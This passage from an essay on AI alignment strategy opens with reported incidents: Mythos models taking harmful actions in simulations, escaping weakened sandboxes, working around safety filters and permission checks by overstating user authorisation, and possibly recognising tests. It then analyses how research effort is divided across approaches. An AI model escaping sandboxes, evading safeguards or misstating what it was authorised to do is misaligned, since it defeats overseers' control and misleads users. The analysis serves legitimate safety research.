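Later models behaved better. In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used something outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

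The exact figures depend heavily on the test. In an earlier set of simulations, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognising tests.

Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

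Outside reviewers broadly accept that the present danger is low, though some have seen much more evidence than others. For its November review of automated research, METR had a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other non-public data. Its October review of misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low, but he worried that Anthropic argues for each model's safety by listing what has changed since the last one. Several supporting claims had become weaker with Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic replied that its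 conclusion had more support than it needed. A company could keep excusing small changes this way after the original argument was no longer convincing. A chain of AIs that vouch for their successors would be vulnerable to the same problem.

### What recoverable failures can tell us

Supporters of partial methods can fairly say that finding and fixing failures worked. Anthropic found the incidents, traced part of the problem to its training and released better-behaved models within months. It had already described a milder form of the misbehaviour in earlier system cards. Nothing in the record suggests that alignment suddenly stopped generalising as the models became more capable.

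Pessimists can point out that Anthropic corrected its mistakes only after the incidents, which would have been too late with an AI capable of irreversible harm. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be about as well aligned as its other models, and learned otherwise only after another company's disclosure prompted a search. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic's first public account treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, and Anthropic later withdrew the claim that the models had believed they were in a simulation.

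The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either side, because both optimists and pessimists should have expected none if the models could not have caused one. How quickly people notice failures is more informative, because the chain of successors depends on it. A delay of seven months is a poor result, even for models that were not trying to hide anything.

The danger can also rise while the failure rate falls. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment section in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered that model its best aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If failures become ten times rarer but each does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm rises tenfold.

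## Who should commit: a researcher, a laboratory or the whole field?

Even if a superhuman AI can be safe only once somebody finds a complete approach, it doesn't follow that everyone should look for it in the same place. The search might go better if everybody worked on the most promising idea, or if each team committed to a different one.

### A hundred long shots

Soares does not want everyone to work on the same solution to the central problem. He expects Wentworth's research on natural abstractions to fail, but he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas like it.

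Soares gives no percentages, so these are illustrative. If each of a hundred independent agendas has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 87%.

For a single agenda to do as well, the same two hundred people would have to raise its chance from 1% to 63%. They might manage this if the agenda lacked only staff. But Soares doubts that the natural abstractions hypothesis is true, at least in the form the plan needs. If a plan's hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, adding researchers cannot raise the plan's chance of success above 1%.

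His remark also supports deep commitment by individuals. If two hundred people were split evenly over a hundred agendas, each agenda would have two people, who would probably need years to finish it. Someone who spread the same years over twenty agendas would be unlikely to finish any of them.

The weak point is the assumption that two people are enough. If an agenda gives almost no protection until ten people have worked on it, a hundred pairs, each on a different agenda, would achieve very little. Soares himself guessed that the research MIRI was supporting, which then had three to six people, would take a century at that pace, but that with fifty people, one of them might make the discovery that makes the rest possible.

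He is also glad that some people try to get around the central problem instead of solving it. But so few people attack it directly that he predicted "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that is too hard.

### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model building would have revealed it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but as a result nobody tried the other method.

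In Kitcher's mathematical version, at most one of the two methods can work, and p is the chance that a given method can work at all. With n chemists using it, its chance of producing the answer is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. If there are N chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

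Suppose there is a 60% chance that X-rays can work and a 30% chance that model building can, k is 0.3 and there are ten chemists. The formula gives 6.2, so six chemists should use X-rays and four should build models. Their chance of finding the structure is then 71%, compared with 57% if all ten use X-rays. The four model builders can agree that X-rays are more promising and still build models, because a seventh person on X-rays would add less to the chance of success than a fourth person on models.

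With three chemists or fewer, all of them should use X-rays. If a fourth joins, that person should build models.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, which is closer to a threshold. Progress is slow at first, speeds up, and then levels off. The table uses his formula for this case and assumes each method needs ten chemists to reach its full potential.

| Chemists | Chance if all use X-rays | Best division (X-rays and models) | Chance with the best division |
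|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 5 and 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 60% | 10 and 0 | 60% |
| 15 | 60% | 9 and 6 | 78% |
| 20 | 60% | 10 and 10 | 90% |

If the five chemists split three and two, their chance falls from 30% to 16%. A small workforce does better by concentrating its effort and a large one by dividing it, as in the earlier example with 10 to 36 units of effort.

Kitcher then asks how a community could reach a good division without anyone in charge. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to win it. In the example with ten chemists and no critical mass, two would switch to model building because they would face less competition there. The community's chance of success would be 68%, nearly as high as under the best division.

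Selfishness works less well when a method needs a critical mass. If twenty chemists all use X-rays, nobody gains by switching to another method alone, because one person can achieve almost nothing with it. But six would gain by switching together. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can make this happen by taking their whole team with them. In alignment, a large funder could similarly fund a group to pursue an approach that no researcher would start alone.

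The model assumes that people know each method's prospects and can recognise a correct answer. Alignment researchers disagree about the prospects of nearly every approach, and Yudkowsky doubts that people would recognise a correct answer. If he is right, a second approach is worth less, because the field might find a solution and not adopt it, but choosing a single approach is also riskier. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a later model in which simulated scientists must discover which approaches are worthwhile. Communities made up entirely of followers, who moved towards what others had already found, did worse than scientists who ignored one another.

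### Covering the assumptions

Nobody can apply Kitcher's formula to alignment without knowing the odds. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, offers a way to diversify without them in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She recommends that different teams work under different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions are likely to be right.

The most important of these assumptions concerns how closely future AI will resemble today's. Researchers who expect it to be similar should experiment on current systems, while those who don't should work on theory or alternative designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to define an AI's goals explicitly or have it learn them from data, and whether a general AI will be one unified agent or many separately trained parts. In 2017 Krakovna thought too few people were studying AI made of separate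 parts, or the safety of less popular learning algorithms.

On this view, a line of research is worth pursuing if it covers a reasonable assumption that other work neglects. Krakovna gives the example of MIRI, whose research was controversial but useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. The value of an approach depends on what everyone else is doing. A researcher who thinks MIRI was probably wrong could still want one team to do its work, but not necessarily a second.

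Krakovna doesn't explain how to decide which assumptions are reasonable or how much effort each deserves. A portfolio could cover a wide range of assumptions and still contain nothing aimed at the problem Soares considers central. He would want a variety of attempts at that problem.

### One company, one design

A company has less freedom than a field, because it must choose between incompatible methods by the time it starts training a system.

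A laboratory has good reasons to choose earlier. Its engineers have to fit the method into everything else they do to the model and understand how the safeguards affect one another. A company that maintained three incompatible ways of training its models would probably do all three badly. A laboratory also has few safety staff to spare. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compares.

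A company can follow one plan itself and pay outsiders to explore others. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* took this position in February 2026, when it announced a $7.5 million grant for independent research. OpenAI is continuing its own programme of scalable methods and gradual release, but it accepts that today's dominant methods may not scale as expected. In that case, "uncorrelated work" outside the company would become especially important.

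Each company has a reason to prefer methods that suit its current models, and those models are similar. The companies therefore risk all ending up with one approach, like Kitcher's chemists, without anyone deciding that they should.

The founders of the non-profit Resolution write in their launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical. They came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment, and launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Resolution competes with AI companies for researchers, so its founders have an interest in this view. They also write that a researcher who joins a company to try something different may find it hard to resist urgent work on current models.

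### Too few people or too little time

The best argument for concentrating a whole field on one plan is that the field has few people and a close deadline. Kitcher's example of the chemists illustrates the shortage of people, and his analysis of rival theories introduces the deadline.

In that analysis, two theories have chances q₁ and q₂ of being right. If everyone works on the right one, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the wrong one, it loses u₁. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the right theory overcomes its current problems. The chance of that is p. With enough people to develop both theories, dividing is better when

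p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If p is 80% and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should divide its effort unless the favourite is more than 70% likely to be right. A deadline makes delay worse, and if it reduces u₂ to a fifth of u₁, that threshold falls to 58%.

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can therefore make a serious argument for a single plan. But that argument depends on one plan standing out as the most promising, and no alignment plan does. Resolution's founders expect a short deadline, yet write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

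The organisation's response is to bring people together without committing them all to one approach. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that it plans a portfolio of under-resourced bets and wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working in several research areas. The head of each area will have substantial freedom over hiring and research direction.

The founders expect partial results in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, Timaeus's learning theory might identify the best moments in training to influence a model's behaviour, while research on supervising AIs more capable than people might help determine what that behaviour should be. Separate organisations that exchanged ideas only every six months would have about six exchanges in three years. The chance to combine results more often is a good reason to put researchers in the same building, but only if they work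 on different approaches.

One large organisation also has drawbacks. It could collapse, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, and several approaches would end at once. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be making the shortage worse for others. They do not currently plan to train people at the start of their careers.

The shortage may ease as AI takes over more of the work. Resolution wants AI systems to run experiments and do informal mathematics, which would let a small team take an approach further. But its founders say AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems and experiments are worthwhile. If so, the number of approaches a field can pursue will depend increasingly on how many people can tell real progress from apparent progress.

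### A plan with an exit

A researcher can commit deeply to a plan without committing to it for life. In MIRI's dialogue about the drone company, Coral values writing a plan down because doing so shows which beliefs to test first, whether those beliefs are consistent, which results should cause alarm, and when the project is falling too far behind to survive.

In an invented example, three researchers want to build an AI lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Their plan depends on three assumptions, which they treat as independent.

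| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Time needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will let the tool read their models' internal activity | 10% | 1 month |
| A tool built on one model still works on a much more capable one | 50% | 3 months |
| Models trained alongside the tool do not learn to lie in ways it misses | 30% | 6 months |

The team should test the second assumption first, because it has the highest chance of failure per month of testing. It should then test access, and finally whether models learn to evade the tool. If the team stops at the first failure, this order takes 6.2 months on average, compared with 8.6 for the reverse order.

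The team then writes down what would end the project. By 30 June 2027, it will try the tool, without adjusting it, on a much more capable model released after the tool was finished. Testers will instruct that model to tell 400 lies among its honest answers. The tool passes if it catches at least 80% of the lies and wrongly flags no more than 1% of the honest answers. If it catches fewer than 60%, the team stops. If the result is in between, the team gets a single three-month extension. With 400 lies, luck should rarely change the result by more than five percentage points, so it is unlikely to turn a clear failure into a pass.

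Suppose a tool that carries over to stronger models would pass 90% of the time, and one that does not would pass 20% of the time. If the team starts with 50% confidence in the assumption, a pass would raise that confidence to 82% and a failure would lower it to 11%.

The plan also needs a date after which success would come too late. If companies will settle the design of their next systems by the end of 2028, and the tool needs two more years of work after the test, the team should stop or find a faster route even if the tool passes. MIRI gave up its main research programme partly because progress was too slow, but it had not published such a date in advance.

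Passing the test would not show that the tool works on a superintelligence. Lying when instructed to is different from hiding a goal, and if Soares is right about the sharp left turn, tests done before the turn are weak evidence about what happens after it. But a tool that already fails on the next model is very unlikely to work on a far stronger one, so the test is much more useful for ruling out a bad plan than for confirming a good one.

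Strict stopping rules can also end work on a correct idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on the theory, which turned out to be broadly right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having this stubborn minority. A failed test is therefore a good reason to move most of the people and money elsewhere, but the field should tolerate a few who continue, especially if they can explain which part of the test they dispute.

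### Where the effort goes now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. Adding up its list of active technical organisations by category gives the following totals.

| Main category of the organisation | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
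| Mixed technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 48 | 8% |

These figures are rough. The list puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation from staff pages and published work. One commenter noticed that past estimates kept rising in later revisions and suggested the true number could be 50% to 100% higher.

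The count also leaves out most of the people who train commercial models to behave well. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work, which it calls iterative alignment. It lists assumptions they tend to share, including that progress is smooth, that models do not develop hidden goals, and that training a model to do what people want also teaches it to avoid what they do not want. If any of these is false, many teams at different companies could fail for the same reason. The field is therefore less diverse than one would expect from the number of organisations.

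In June 2026 the post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. The exceptions it listed were the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academic and independent researchers. It counted most other safety work as indirect, including policy, tests of dangerous abilities, and ways to control AIs that may be misaligned. Its two authors later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and said they were not confident about where to draw the line between direct and indirect work.

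One respondent estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervision, honesty and interpretability in current models. They agreed that people undervalue methods meant to work at any level of capability, but expected incremental work to help as well. Another respondent distinguished those methods from ones that need to work only on the first superintelligent AIs, which might be enough if those AIs have time to align their successors. So the size of the shortage depends on whether people have to find a complete approach themselves or can leave that to AIs.

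Funding for less common approaches has grown quickly. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the year before July 2025. The £15 million British fund later grew to £27 million, or about $36 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, on subjects ranging from cryptography to economics and cognitive science. This resembles the portfolio Krakovna had recommended, but the funding may not continue. The government planned a second round for the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

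Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has made a grant more than four times the size of the British fund to a single organisation, Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million for Resolution and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Some of the money will go to researchers elsewhere, and Resolution's own teams are meant to pursue different ideas. But those teams will all report to the same chief scientist and, at first, depend on the same funder, so a mistake by either could affect every approach.

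Soares's and Krakovna's standards both support adding people to the least crowded part of the field. The table's theory category could grow from twelve people to a hundred without taking more than a sixth of the technical workforce from other approaches. Whether those hundred should form ten teams or fifty depends on how many people an approach needs before it begins to work, which nobody has measured.
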